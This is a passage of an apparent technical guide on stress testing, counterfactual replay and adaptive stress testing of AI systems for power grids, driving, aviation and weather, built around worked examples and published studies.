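A filter for generated scenarios has to remove impossible cases without removing disastrous ones. It should reject cases with negative demand or a wind farm producing more than its capacity. It should also reject cases where the starting state has no power-flow solution, because the grid was running before the disturbance. If there is no solution after the disturbance, the team should keep the case, because this may indicate the voltage collapse that the test is meant to reveal.

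Training a generator to prefer workable grids similarly steers it away from grids near collapse, where an assistant most needs testing. Xiao and colleagues' method is therefore better suited to making starting states, to which the team can add harsh weather and outages from other sources.

The severity label should describe the conditions, such as demand as a share of line capacity. If the team based it on how badly the assistant did, the hardest cases would by definition be the ones the assistant failed. Weather researchers often express likelihood as a return period. A 1-in-100-year event, for example, has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. If nobody can estimate the likelihood, it is better to label it "unknown" than to guess.

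Percentiles of recorded events can also be used to set a scenario's severity, but labels such as "extreme" can mislead. *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026) sets the severity of its scenarios from EAGLE-I outage records. Its "extreme" coastal storm is at the 90th percentile, so about one in ten recorded impacts was larger.

### A severity sweep

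A severity sweep raises the stress in steps and compares the system with its baseline at each step. In an illustrative case, line A is out on a hot afternoon, lines B and C can together carry 900 MW, and generators in the city can add 100 MW. The baseline is the operators' written procedure, which leaves the old line D idle and disconnects some customers when supply runs short. The assistant connects line D, which adds 150 MW, but it has never learned to disconnect customers.

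| Demand in the city (MW) | Unserved demand, operators' procedure (MW) | Unserved demand, assistant (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 950 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,050 | 50 | 0 |
| 1,100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,150 | 150 | 0 |
| 1,200 | 200 | 1,100 |

On a graph, the two curves separate just above 1,000 MW, where the operators begin to disconnect customers but the assistant does not need to. They cross between 1,150 and 1,200 MW. At 1,200 MW, B and C are each 25 MW over their limits and the assistant has no remedy left. Both trip after 15 minutes, D trips too, and the city has only its own 100 MW. The team should repeat the sweep in smaller steps between 1,150 and 1,200 MW to find where the collapse begins. In a real sweep, each row would average many scenarios, with the same ones used for the assistant and the baseline.

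Whether the operators' procedure or the assistant is better overall depends on the likelihood labels. Suppose these conditions bring demand of 1,050 MW once a year and 1,200 MW once in 20 years. The procedure then leaves an average of 60 MW unserved per year (50 + 200/20), and the assistant leaves 55 MW (1,100/20). If the severe case comes once in 10 years, the averages rise to 70 MW for the procedure and 110 MW for the assistant. Few records are long enough to tell those two frequencies apart, so it would be wiser to train the assistant to disconnect customers than to argue about the average.

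### What stress tests have found in grid AI

Normal conditions can hide differences between controllers. In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained five controllers on a simplified grid with 36 substations, then froze them so they could not adapt during testing. The team ran each controller separately with an uncorrected demand forecast, a corrected estimate and the true values. When demand varied normally, all 75 runs lasted the full 3,000 steps.

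Hu and colleagues then made every departure from normal demand 1.4 times as large, so that 10% above normal became 14% above. Of 50 runs with each version, 45 reached the end with the forecast, 48 with the corrected estimate and 49 with the true values. They chose the factor of 1.4 using separate data before comparing the forecast with the corrected estimate, so they could not pick a level that favoured their correction method. The 50 runs shared only ten demand scenarios, so the gap between 45 and 48 is weak evidence by itself. A broader performance score was better with the corrected estimate in nine of the ten scenarios. The test did not change outages or renewable output.

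In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress-tested two controllers that schedule 54 generators on a 118-bus grid. They trained one controller only to cut costs, and penalised the other for overloads and for keeping too little reserve.

| Rate of line overloads | Normal conditions | Line limits cut to 85% | Demand raised by 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on cost alone | 36% | 49% | 41% |
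| Trained with penalties | 6% | 16% | 9% |

The penalised controller is much safer in every column, but its overload rate nearly triples when line limits fall. It also costs £3.50 million a day to run, compared with £1.58 million for the other controller. Neither would be fit for a real grid, since both overload lines even in normal conditions. The tests apply the two stresses separately, although heat often causes both at once. If flows rise in proportion to demand, the two together would increase line loading by about 35%, compared with 15% to 18% for either alone.

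A test grid can be too easy. Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, point out that some standard test networks don't limit how much power their lines can carry, so raising demand cannot cause congestion. They added realistic limits to a 100-bus grid, copied it to make grids of up to 100,000 buses, and wrote planning tasks at six levels of difficulty. They then tested a language-model agent ten times on each combination of grid size and difficulty level, with an OpenAI model and again with a DeepSeek model.

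The agent solved tasks only at the two easiest levels, and only on the grids of 100 and 1,000 buses. At level 3, where it had to test single outages near a new load, the OpenAI version never sent an outage to the simulator. The agent failed on the larger grids because its supporting software was too slow and overloaded the model with data. A later version can handle the two easiest levels on 10,000 buses. Both language models are now out of date, so the difficulty scale is likely to stay useful longer than the scores.

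### Tests outside power grids

In water management, *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models of rivers and catchments obey physical laws. One test multiplies the largest storm in a generated record by 2, 5 and 10. At least 10% of the added rain must run off, and the added runoff must not exceed the added rain by more than a small tolerance. Other tests change the temperature or the time step. A flood-forecasting neural network failed 6 of the 11 tests that apply to models reporting only runoff. Conventional models passed 76% of their tests and AI-based models passed 74%, which suggests that such failures are not peculiar to AI.

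Language models also have trouble forecasting floods with little or no precedent. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) reports that a forecasting system underestimated the largest flood on record no matter which of five language models it used.

For telecoms, the joint power and communications study tests how outages spread between the two networks. Its extreme coastal storm scenario starts with 37 substations affected and 158 pieces of equipment out of action. The study tests the networks, not AI, but the same scenarios could be used to test an AI system that restores service. Published stress tests of railway AI with comparable figures are hard to find.

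*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI weather models with the main European physics-based forecast on real extremes, using heat in 2022 that broke the 1979–2017 record for its place, month and hour. Between 39% and 45% of these records were hotter than all 50 of the physics-based system's forecasts. For the AI model WeatherNext2, the figure was 9% to 17%. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based system's figure to between 9% and 16%, but its probabilities were still less accurate than the AI models'.

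Zhang and colleagues found that AI models underestimate record heat, but Wessel and colleagues attribute much of that result to comparing single forecasts of different kinds. An AI model trained to minimise average error predicts the middle of the range of possible outcomes, which smooths out extremes, whereas a single physics-based run simulates one possible outcome. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), which covers 178 tropical cyclones, also finds that AI models now in operation improve on the physics-based system in several respects.

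The choice of reference data affects the result. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 local heat records, but only 317,268 appear in both. When measured against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and at some forecast times the physics-based system gave better probabilities for records. The AI models again did better when measured against readings from 5,778 weather stations. A local record is also not always new to a model, because the training data may include similar heat elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues point to a stricter design, in which researchers remove extreme events from the training data and retrain the model.

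### Are the cases realistic?

The main objection to synthetic tests is that they may be unrealistic or share the blind spots of whatever generated them. Resemblance to real data doesn't rule out either problem. On the 36-bus network, the random-walk grids matched the original's pattern of connections more closely than the trained generator's grids did, but fewer of them worked. A team should check that its cases behave like the real network, as well as resemble it. When the assistant fails a case, an engineer should also ask whether that case could happen.

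People are harder to simulate than equipment. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a survey of road-traffic simulation, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) find that popular simulators move the surrounding vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded journeys. Neither method captures how much drivers' reactions vary. A railway stress test has the same problem if its simulated passengers wait on a closed platform when real passengers would crowd onto the next one.

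To look for blind spots, a team can withhold the worst recorded events while building the generator, then check whether the generator produces anything as severe. If it doesn't, it makes extremes too mild or too rare. Passing this check shows only that the generator could have produced events as severe as those in the past. Adding a second generator helps less if both learned from the same records.

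A team can also test the stress set on systems with known defects. Li and colleagues do this with 59 deliberately broken models, each of which has to fail the test designed to catch it, and 18 physically exact ones, which have to pass. One of the broken models never lets daily runoff exceed 25 millimetres. It failed the extreme-rain test on six of ten randomly generated weather records and passed on the other four, so a test with one record would miss the defect 40% of the time. A test with three of the ten records would catch it in 116 of the 120 possible combinations. For the grid assistant, the equivalent would be a copy that stops responding when demand exceeds 1,100 MW, and the stress set would be too weak if that copy passed.

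## Replaying events with one thing changed

A stress test shows whether the power stays on in harsh conditions, but not why. If the city in the three-line example gets through a hot afternoon, the reason might be the assistant, the spare generators or a drop in the wind. Counterfactual simulation distinguishes between these explanations by rerunning the same case with one thing changed.

The team can change the decisions, a condition or the assistant itself. To see whether the assistant would have prevented last year's blackout, the team replays the recorded event with the assistant's decisions in place of the operators'. To see whether the assistant depends on a good wind forecast, the team reruns a scenario with a worse forecast and changes nothing else. To see whether one part of the assistant is worth keeping, the team removes that part and reruns the whole set of scenarios, a method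 machine-learning researchers call ablation.

Replaying a real event takes the most guesswork because the record is incomplete. In the other two uses, the original case is usually a simulation, so the team knows everything about it.

### Infer, change, simulate

The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out the standard procedure for questions of this kind. It treats the outcome as a function of the decision and of the conditions that nobody controlled:

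outcome = f(decision, conditions)

The record contains the decision and the outcome, but only some of the conditions. The team first infers the missing conditions by finding values for which the simulator, f, fits the record. It then replaces the decision and runs the simulator forward with the inferred conditions unchanged. Pearl calls these steps abduction, action and prediction.

The record for the three-line grid includes the 950 MW transfer after the operator cut wind output, but not how much the wind farms could have produced without the cut. The team can estimate that from the wind speed. If the estimate is an extra 100 MW, the lines have to carry 1,050 MW under the assistant's plan, with 150 MW on line D and 450 MW on each of B and C.

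If the team skipped the first step and used the recorded 950 MW, the assistant's plan would seem to put only 400 MW on each line, because the plan would benefit from a wind cut that the assistant never ordered.

The inference usually gives a range. If the missing wind power was between 60 and 180 MW, lines B and C would each have carried between 430 and 490 MW, within their 500 MW limit. If the missing power could have been as much as 220 MW, the lines might have reached 510 MW, and the replay would not show whether the plan was safe.

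### Why the answer weakens as the rerun goes on

The simulator can calculate how power flows respond to a changed decision, but people respond too. With 100 MW more wind power on the grid, the electricity price might have been lower, and the owner of a gas plant that started at 15:30 might not have started it. If the team keeps the recorded start, the rerun contains a reaction to events that no longer happen. If the team models the owner's choice instead, the result depends on that model.

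One remedy is to keep the rerun short. The self-driving taxi company Waymo has used counterfactual simulation to study moments when a test driver took over from its software. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the simulation keeps the real behaviour of all road users up to the takeover and covers only the next few seconds. When an operator rejects an assistant's advice, a grid company could run the same kind of short simulation to see what would have happened if the operator had accepted it.

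*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) gives a rule for where to restart. If a failure occurs at step n, the rerun begins at step

n − (reaction time / length of a step), with the fraction rounded up

If a grid remedy takes 12 minutes and the simulation runs in five-minute steps, the rerun would begin three steps before the failure. Starting earlier could change the whole course of the simulation. If changing a decision at that point prevents the failure, the failure was avoidable. If no change helps, the cause may lie further back, or the failure may have been unavoidable.

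A short rerun can also miss problems that appear later. Connecting line D looks good at 15:00 but leaves the grid without a spare line for the evening. The team therefore has to run some replays for longer, and should repeat those with several assumptions about how people would have reacted. A conclusion that holds under all of them deserves more trust than one that depends on the gas plant's owner behaving in a particular way.

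### Fatal crashes replayed with an automated driver

Some of the most detailed replays in which an AI system makes the decisions come from road traffic. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They obtained usable records for 92, then excluded crashes involving vehicles unlike Waymo's, roads with speed limits above 45 mph or places that had changed too much, which left 72. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would use the results or for what.

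The Waymo team replaced one human driver at a time with the company's software. The software replaced the driver whose unexpected move started the crash in 52 replays, and the driver who had to respond in the other 39.

Starting the software in the original car's exact position would have spoiled many replays. If the human was driving 20 mph over the limit, for example, software that obeys the limit would reach the junction later and miss the other car by luck. Scanlon and colleagues therefore shifted the starting point so that a similar collision would occur if the software did nothing to avoid it. As a result, the replay shows how the software handles the same danger, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the software had been driving that day.

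The other road user followed a fixed path without trying to avoid the collision, which usually makes the test harder because real drivers often brake. When the team didn't know exactly when a traffic light had changed from green to amber, they tried the possible times in half-second steps and kept the worst result. They also ran every case five times, because parts of the software and simulator vary between runs, and found almost no difference.

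The software avoided all 52 crashes in the initiating role, mostly through ordinary driving, such as stopping at red lights and staying in its lane. In the responding role, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes, 20 of them without braking hard or swerving, and reduced the severity of four. The other three, in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, were unchanged.

These results come from situations in which a human driver had already failed. The set includes no case that people handle well and the software handles badly, so it could not reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on other tests for such crashes. A grid team that replays only blackouts would have the same problem, so it should also replay ordinary days and near misses, where the operators' decisions worked and the assistant could do worse.

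The reconstructions also add uncertainty. Each crash had only one reconstruction, which left out most of the surrounding traffic. The software avoided some collisions by small margins, so a slightly different speed or position could have reversed those results.

#### A fairer baseline

The people in the original crashes are a weak baseline, because some may have been drunk, tired or distracted. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared the software with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger, which makes the model more consistent than any real driver. In 16 replayed conflicts, the software prevented 12 collisions and the model prevented ten. Serious-injury risk fell by 93% with the software and by 84% with the model.

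The 16 cases are probably those from the earlier study in which the software had to brake hard or swerve, since it also avoided 12 such crashes in that study and made four less severe. The software's lead of two collisions in 16 cases is too small to show a difference, although its injury figures were also better. The comparison leaves out situations that one driver would have avoided entering.

Waymo (2026) has since developed a fuller model with TU Delft that simulates how a careful driver interprets a situation, anticipates risks and chooses between braking and swerving. A similar model of a grid operator would have to include the time needed to notice an alarm, find a remedy and telephone a power station, because without those delays the baseline would respond faster than any real control room.

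### Two blackouts replayed without an AI

The published simulations of the Texas and Iberian blackouts described here changed equipment, customer demand or grid conditions, and did not test AI systems. They still show how much a team would have to reconstruct before adding an AI.

#### Texas, February 2021

*An Open-source Extendable Model and Corrective Measure Assessment* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) recreates the Texas blackout on an artificial grid with 2,000 buses. Because the real grid's layout is not public, the researchers adjusted the artificial one to match published data on power plants, demand and outages. They used DC power flow, which is reasonable because the main problem was too little generation rather than unstable voltage.

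The record did not include how much electricity people would have used if the power had stayed on, so Wu and colleagues substituted the demand forecast from seven days earlier. They used weather data to estimate how much wind power would have been generated without the storm's damage. For each hour, the simulation then disconnected demand in small steps until the remaining generators and lines could supply the rest and still keep enough in reserve.

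The simulated blackout left 929.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of demand unserved, about 7% less than the 998.8 GWh in the real one. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both numbers depend on the same demand forecast. The "real" figure is forecast demand minus recorded demand. If people would have used more heating than forecast, both numbers are too low.

Wu and colleagues then changed one measure at a time. Protecting 60% of generating capacity against cold reduced the unserved demand to 40.8 GWh, and protecting about 80% prevented the blackout. A program that paid customers to reduce demand saved 67.5 GWh for each gigawatt enrolled.

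Comparing two runs of the same model removes errors that affect both equally, so the large effect of cold protection is fairly convincing. The exact level of protection at which the blackout disappears is less certain, because the 40.8 GWh left at 60% protection is smaller than the 69 GWh gap between the simulated and real blackouts.

In a later study, *How Much Demand Flexibility Could Have Spared Texas from the 2021 Outage?*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) modelled customers' reactions on an experiment that gave households lottery coupons for using less power at busy times. They assumed that households that had already lost part of their supply would respond less. They also judged that higher prices would not have reduced demand further, because wholesale prices were at their maximum and people value electricity differently in an emergency. These choices are sensible, but an experiment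 with gift cards as prizes is limited evidence of how families in freezing homes would respond.

#### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout began with high voltage. Generators disconnected to avoid damage, which removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. More than 2.5 gigawatts of generation went offline in about 78 seconds. A 49-member expert panel found many interacting causes in its final report, published in March by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators.

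The panel ran simulations with some of those causes changed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that larger reserves for controlling reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to sudden changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that some commentators had blamed a lack of inertia, a popular explanation that the simulations helped rule out.

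A team replaying the event with an AI assistant would have to choose a starting time. At 12:32, as the voltage began its final rise, operators still had unused shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power and lower the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides, says about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected. But operators had to connect the rest by hand, and they ran out of time. If a simulation connected the reactors as soon as the assistant recommended it, the results would greatly overstate how much the assistant could have helped.

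The team could instead start the replay half an hour earlier, when operators were dealing with grid oscillations and the steps they took to calm them also raised the voltage. An assistant might have found a better remedy. But exports and generator output could then have been quite different from the record by 12:32, so the replay would depend heavily on how the team modelled them. The team would also have to estimate how small rooftop solar systems that grid operators could not observe would have behaved.

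Because the problem was voltage, DC power flow would be useless for this replay. The team would need a dynamic model with the generators' actual protection settings, some of which did not match the rules. The panel recommends saving a shared snapshot of the European grid model immediately after any major event, which would help both investigators and teams that later want to test an AI on that event.

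### Changing one condition

When the original case is a simulation, the team can copy it exactly by reusing its random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. The same seed produces the same sequence of numbers, so the original and changed versions get the same random weather, demand and breakdowns, as long as they use the numbers in the same order.

Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) used this method in *ICR-Drive* to test two AI drivers that follow written directions. They kept the simulated route, weather, traffic and seed fixed and changed only the wording of the directions. For each route, they wrote eight paraphrases, eight vague versions, eight versions with typing errors and eight misleading versions.

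On short routes, paraphrasing lowered one driver's score from 70 to 55 and the other's from 70 to 61. Misleading orders roughly halved both scores. On longer routes, paraphrasing raised the first driver's score from 36 to 41, and typing errors raised it from 36 to 45.

A small difference early on a long route probably puts the car in different traffic later, where chance plays a large part. That explanation is more plausible than typing errors making directions clearer. Repeating each route with several seeds would show how much scores vary when the wording stays the same. A team testing a grid assistant that takes written requests should likewise repeat each request with several seeds before attributing a change in score to the wording.

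### Removing one component

Some simulated weeks are hard for any controller, and others are easy. If two versions face different weeks, the one with easier weeks may win for that reason alone. Pairing gives both versions the same weeks, so that much of the difference in difficulty cancels. For two scores A and B, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when both versions tend to do well or badly in the same weeks. If each version is tested on separate random weeks, the covariance is zero, so the difference between them is noisier.

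Krame Kadurha and colleagues used paired runs to test the parts of their controller for the 118-bus grid. One part, which they call the dispatch program, calculates adjustments to generators, storage and renewable output. The full controller completed 706 of 764 scenarios, and a version without the dispatch program completed 682. The paired results are more informative than the totals:

| | Completed without the program | Failed without the program |
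|---|---|---|
| Completed by the full controller | 663 | 43 |
| Failed by the full controller | 19 | 39 |

In 702 scenarios, both versions had the same result, so those cases say nothing about which is better. The McNemar test uses only the other 62. Removing the program lost 43 scenarios and gained 19. If the program made no difference, each of the 62 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like the toss of a coin. The test adds up the chances of a split at least as uneven as 43 to 19 in either direction:

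p = 2 × (probability of 19 or fewer heads in 62 tosses) ≈ 0.003

Such an uneven split would happen by chance about three times in a thousand. If the same totals had come from two separate sets of 764 scenarios, a standard test would give p ≈ 0.03. Pairing roughly halves the variance here, so an unpaired test would need about twice as many scenarios for the same precision.

The program's improvement is 24 scenarios in 764, or 3.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 5 points. The p-value does not measure the size of this improvement. The 19 scenarios in which the grid survived only without the program also deserve attention. Engineers could replay each one to find the first decision that differed.

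Two tests can produce the same total but give evidence of different strength. The controller completed 689 scenarios without the part that prepares for announced outages, and also 689 without a set of extra substation layouts. But removing the outage preparation lost 23 scenarios and gained six (p = 0.002). Removing the layouts lost 42 and gained 25, which is much closer to an even split (p = 0.050).

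Testing many parts also makes it more likely that at least one will appear to have an effect by chance. Krame Kadurha and colleagues removed nine parts in turn and found that six had an effect at the usual 0.05 threshold. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0056. Only three parts meet this threshold: the dispatch program, the existing optimisation program and the preparation for announced outages.

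Pairing doesn't make a very small test reliable. The same controller accepted a new setting if its average gain over paired scenarios was large compared with the variation in those gains. In the competition's validation phase, an alternative setting led by 16.5 points on ten scenarios, and the controller adopted it. On the 208 validation scenarios, the score rose by only 0.78 points, which could easily be chance. In the final phase, the alternative was 4.2 points behind on the ten scenarios, so the controller kept the original.

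#### The same seed can give different outages

In the 118-bus benchmark, the opponent causes the unannounced outages. The seed sets its schedule, but which line it disconnects depends partly on how heavily each line is loaded. The most loaded line in a region is four times as likely to be disconnected as the least loaded. Two controllers that route power differently can therefore lose different lines at the same moment, even with the same seed.

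The number of outages can differ too. The opponent cannot start a new outage in a region where one of its target lines is already out of service, and the full controller exploits this rule. Over the same 764 scenarios, the opponent caused 1,226 outages against the baseline that did nothing and 3,513 against the baseline that reconnected lines. Reconnecting a line made its region a target again, which helps explain why this seemingly sensible baseline did worse than doing nothing.

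The 3.1-point gain from the dispatch program therefore includes both any effect the program had on the outages and its effect on how well the controller handled them. To separate the two, a team could write a fixed list of outages, with a line and time for each, and apply it to both versions. This suits outages caused by lightning, which strikes regardless of what the controller does. An intelligent attacker would respond to the controller's actions, so a fixed list would be unrealistic for simulating attacks.

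The pairing can also break when each simulation draws all its random numbers from a single sequence. If one version uses an extra number at 09:00, every later draw shifts by one, and the two versions get different weather from then on. Using separate sequences for weather, demand and equipment faults prevents this. Once the pairing works, a search algorithm can look for the scenarios where the two versions differ most, a method called differential adaptive stress testing.

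### Using the log without a simulator

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new system would have done from logged decisions and their results alone. It needs no model of the network. In the simplest version, each logged case counts more if the new system is likely to choose the same action and less if it is not:

weight = (probability that the new system takes the logged action) / (probability that the operators took it)

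The estimate is the average of each result multiplied by its weight. Suppose a log covers 100 similar afternoons. Operators cut wind power on 90 of them and connected line D on the other ten. If the assistant being tested would always connect D, each of those ten afternoons has a weight of 1/0.1, or 10, and the other 90 have a weight of zero. The estimate therefore depends on only ten afternoons, and a single overload among them would change the estimated failure rate from 0% to 10%.

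If the operators never connected D, the log has no data on what happens when someone does. Calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero, and collecting data from more similar afternoons would not help. This is a serious limitation for infrastructure AI, because companies often want an assistant to find remedies that operators overlook. Written procedures make the problem worse, since operators who follow them always respond to the same situation in the same way.

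Long sequences cause a similar problem. Even if an assistant had a 99% chance of agreeing with the operators on each of the 2,016 decisions in a benchmark week, independently of the other decisions, the chance of agreeing on all of them would be less than two in a billion, so almost no complete week in the log would match what the assistant would do.

Estimates from the log can also be wrong when operators acted on information that it does not record. For example, they might have connected D only after an engineer phoned to say it was in good condition. D would then have an excellent record, and an assistant that connected it without such a call would do worse than estimated.

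A team can instead train a model on the log to predict the result of each action, then use it to fill the gaps. For actions that operators rarely took, though, the model extrapolates from other situations. Doubly robust methods combine such a model with the weights and can give a sound estimate if either one is accurate. They still cannot supply evidence about an action that never appears in the log.

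Off-policy evaluation works best for frequent decisions with quick results, where people have made different choices in similar situations. Rerouting individual flights around a storm might qualify if the log records why controllers chose each route. For rare emergencies and untried remedies, the team needs a simulator, which it can check against the log for actions that operators have taken.

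## Searching for scenarios that cause failure

In a stress test or a replay, the team decides which situations to simulate, while in an adversarial search, an algorithm chooses them and uses the result of each run to pick the next. This helps most when failures are rare. If an assistant fails on one afternoon in a million, 10,000 random afternoons have only a 1% chance of including a failure. A search can start from the afternoons that came closest to failure and vary them. The opponent in the 118-bus benchmark chooses outages by a fixed random rule and doesn't learn which ones the controller handles badly, so it is not an adversarial search in this sense.

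### Any failure, the worst failure or the most likely one

The simplest goal of a search is to find any failure. Engineers call this falsification because a single failure disproves the claim that the system never fails. The goal can also be to find the most harmful failure or the most likely one, and these may be very different events.

Suppose line A on the three-line grid has failed, 1,050 MW is flowing to the city, and the assistant has connected the old line D. Lines B and C carry 450 MW each and D carries 150 MW. If D then fails, B and C rise to 525 MW each, 25 MW over their limits. The assistant takes too long to ask for less wind power, so the operators disconnect 50 MW of customers. If B fails instead, C and D together cannot carry the load. The assistant has never learned to disconnect customers, so both lines trip and the city loses all 1,050 MW.

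Assume that A has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on such an afternoon. After that, D has a 1 in 200 chance of failing and B has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

| Outages | Probability | Supply lost | Average loss per afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then D | 1 in 20,000 | 50 MW | 0.0025 MW |
| A, then B | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,050 MW | 0.00105 MW |

A search for the worst failure finds the loss of A then B, while a search for the most likely failure finds the loss of A then D. The second result is more useful to the assistant's developers because losing D does no harm under the operators' plan.

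A search with no constraints is even less useful. If it can cause any number of outages, the worst scenario is the loss of every line at once, which no assistant could handle. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example from driving. A search that controls an oncoming car can always cause a crash by making it swerve into your lane at the last moment.

One remedy is to limit the number of disturbances in a scenario, for example to two outages. This rules out the most absurd scenarios but treats the sequences A then D and A then B as equally useful findings. Giving each disturbance a probability distinguishes them, but someone has to supply the probabilities.

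### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. It treats the search as a sequence of decisions, which a reinforcement-learning algorithm improves by trial and error:

1. The search algorithm chooses a disturbance for the next time step.
2. The simulator applies the disturbance and lets the system under test respond.
3. The simulator returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether the system has failed. If the run ends without a failure, it can also return how close the system came.
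4. The algorithm converts this information into a reward, which guides its choices in later runs.

The goal is to

maximise p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ), subject to the run ending in failure

where each x is the disturbance at one step and p(x) is its likelihood in the situation at that moment. The reward has three parts:

- at each step before the end, log p(x)
- at the end of a run with a failure, a fixed bonus, which can be zero
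- at the end of a run without a failure, minus the miss distance, a measure of how far the system was from failing

The logarithms work because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. In the example above, with a bonus of zero, A then D has a reward of ln(1/100) + ln(1/200), or −9.9, so it ranks higher than A then B, which has a reward of −13.8. The reward doesn't depend on severity, so once the algorithm has found a failure, it searches only for a more likely one.

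The miss distance needs the right scale. On a quiet afternoon when no line fails, A, B and C carry 350 MW each, 150 MW below their limits. The log-probability is close to 0, so the reward is about −150, which is worse than the reward for either failure. If the team measured the same gap as a share of the limit, the reward would be about −0.3. The quiet afternoon would then score higher than both failures, and the algorithm would learn to avoid failures. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) prevents this by adding a large fixed penalty to every run that ends without a failure.

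#### Choosing the next disturbance

Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs. The algorithm builds a tree in which each branch is a disturbance it has tried. In each run, it follows promising branches to the edge of the tree, adds a new branch, then chooses random disturbances until the run ends. It then uses the run's total reward to update its estimate of the reward from each branch it followed.

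At each point in the tree, it picks the branch with the highest value of

average reward so far + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times it has tried that branch, and c sets how strongly it favours exploration. Lee and colleagues set c to 100. After 100 visits, a branch tried 50 times gets an extra 30 points and a branch tried twice gets 152. An unpromising start therefore doesn't rule out a branch for good.

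Disturbances such as wind or a pilot's turn can take infinitely many values, so the algorithm could keep trying new ones without learning about any of them. Lee and colleagues limit the number of disturbances tried at each point to about 0.5 × N^0.85, where N is the number of visits to that point. This allows roughly 25 disturbances after 100 visits.

The method can also test software whose inner workings are hidden. In that case, the search chooses random seeds instead of disturbances, and it can return to any earlier point by restarting the simulation and replaying the seeds. The simulator must still report how likely each disturbance was.

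### Near collisions with ACAS X

Airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. For decades this system was TCAS, whose rules engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, uses decision logic optimised by a computer. Lee and colleagues, who were part of the ACAS X validation team, searched for failures in prototypes that the FAA gave them as compiled programs.

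They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. A statistical model based on US radar data supplied realistic starting positions that were likely to lead to one. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction from ACAS X to follow. The pilots always obeyed its instructions, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three.

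Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found near collisions in 18. This 18% is not the failure rate of ACAS X, because the encounters were dangerous from the start and the search kept only the best-scoring of the 2,000 runs. Random sampling found no near collisions when given the same computing time as the tree search.

They sorted the near collisions by hand and found several patterns:

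- **Badly timed crossings.** The aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had given an instruction but before the pilots responded. In one case, the aircraft that was told to climb began its climb from below the other one.
- **Fast turns and descents.** One aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended quickly, which left little time to react.
- **Pilots moving the wrong way.** During the delay, a pilot manoeuvred hard against the instruction before obeying it. ACAS X resolved most cases of this kind.
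- **Sudden swerves.** Two aircraft were about to pass safely at different heights when one accelerated towards the other.

Most near collisions had more than one of these causes. Lee and colleagues concluded that such combinations would be very rare in real flying. They considered the sudden swerves even less likely than their model implied, because the simulator left out the earlier warning that real pilots get about nearby traffic. ACAS X could guard against swerves by alerting pilots sooner, but it would then give more unnecessary alerts in ordinary encounters.

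The team based this conclusion mainly on its knowledge of how pilots fly. The model assigned one of the badly timed crossings a likelihood of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but this is a probability density, so its value depends on the units of speed and turn rate. It can help rank similar encounters, but it cannot be used to estimate how many years would pass between such events.

#### A design problem with three aircraft

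In 100 encounters between three aircraft, the search found 25 near collisions. Some came from a weakness in how the systems coordinate. When two aircraft meet, their systems exchange messages so that one goes up and the other goes down. With three aircraft, each pair does this separately, so an aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally, that aircraft stays level while the others climb or descend around it. In those cases, all three received conflicting messages and then instructions to keep the same vertical speed, so they closed in on one another without separating in height.

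The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, and they and the TCAS team were working on it. The search had no information about it, so the rediscovery is good evidence that the method can find real design faults as well as strange pilot behaviour. A grid company should test for a similar fault if neighbouring regions each have their own assistant and the assistants coordinate only in pairs.

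### Finding cases where only the new system fails

A new system can be safer overall and still fail where the old one coped. Differential adaptive stress testing looks for these cases by running both systems in parallel with the same random seeds. The reward is

result for the new system − result for the old system + log-likelihoods of both runs

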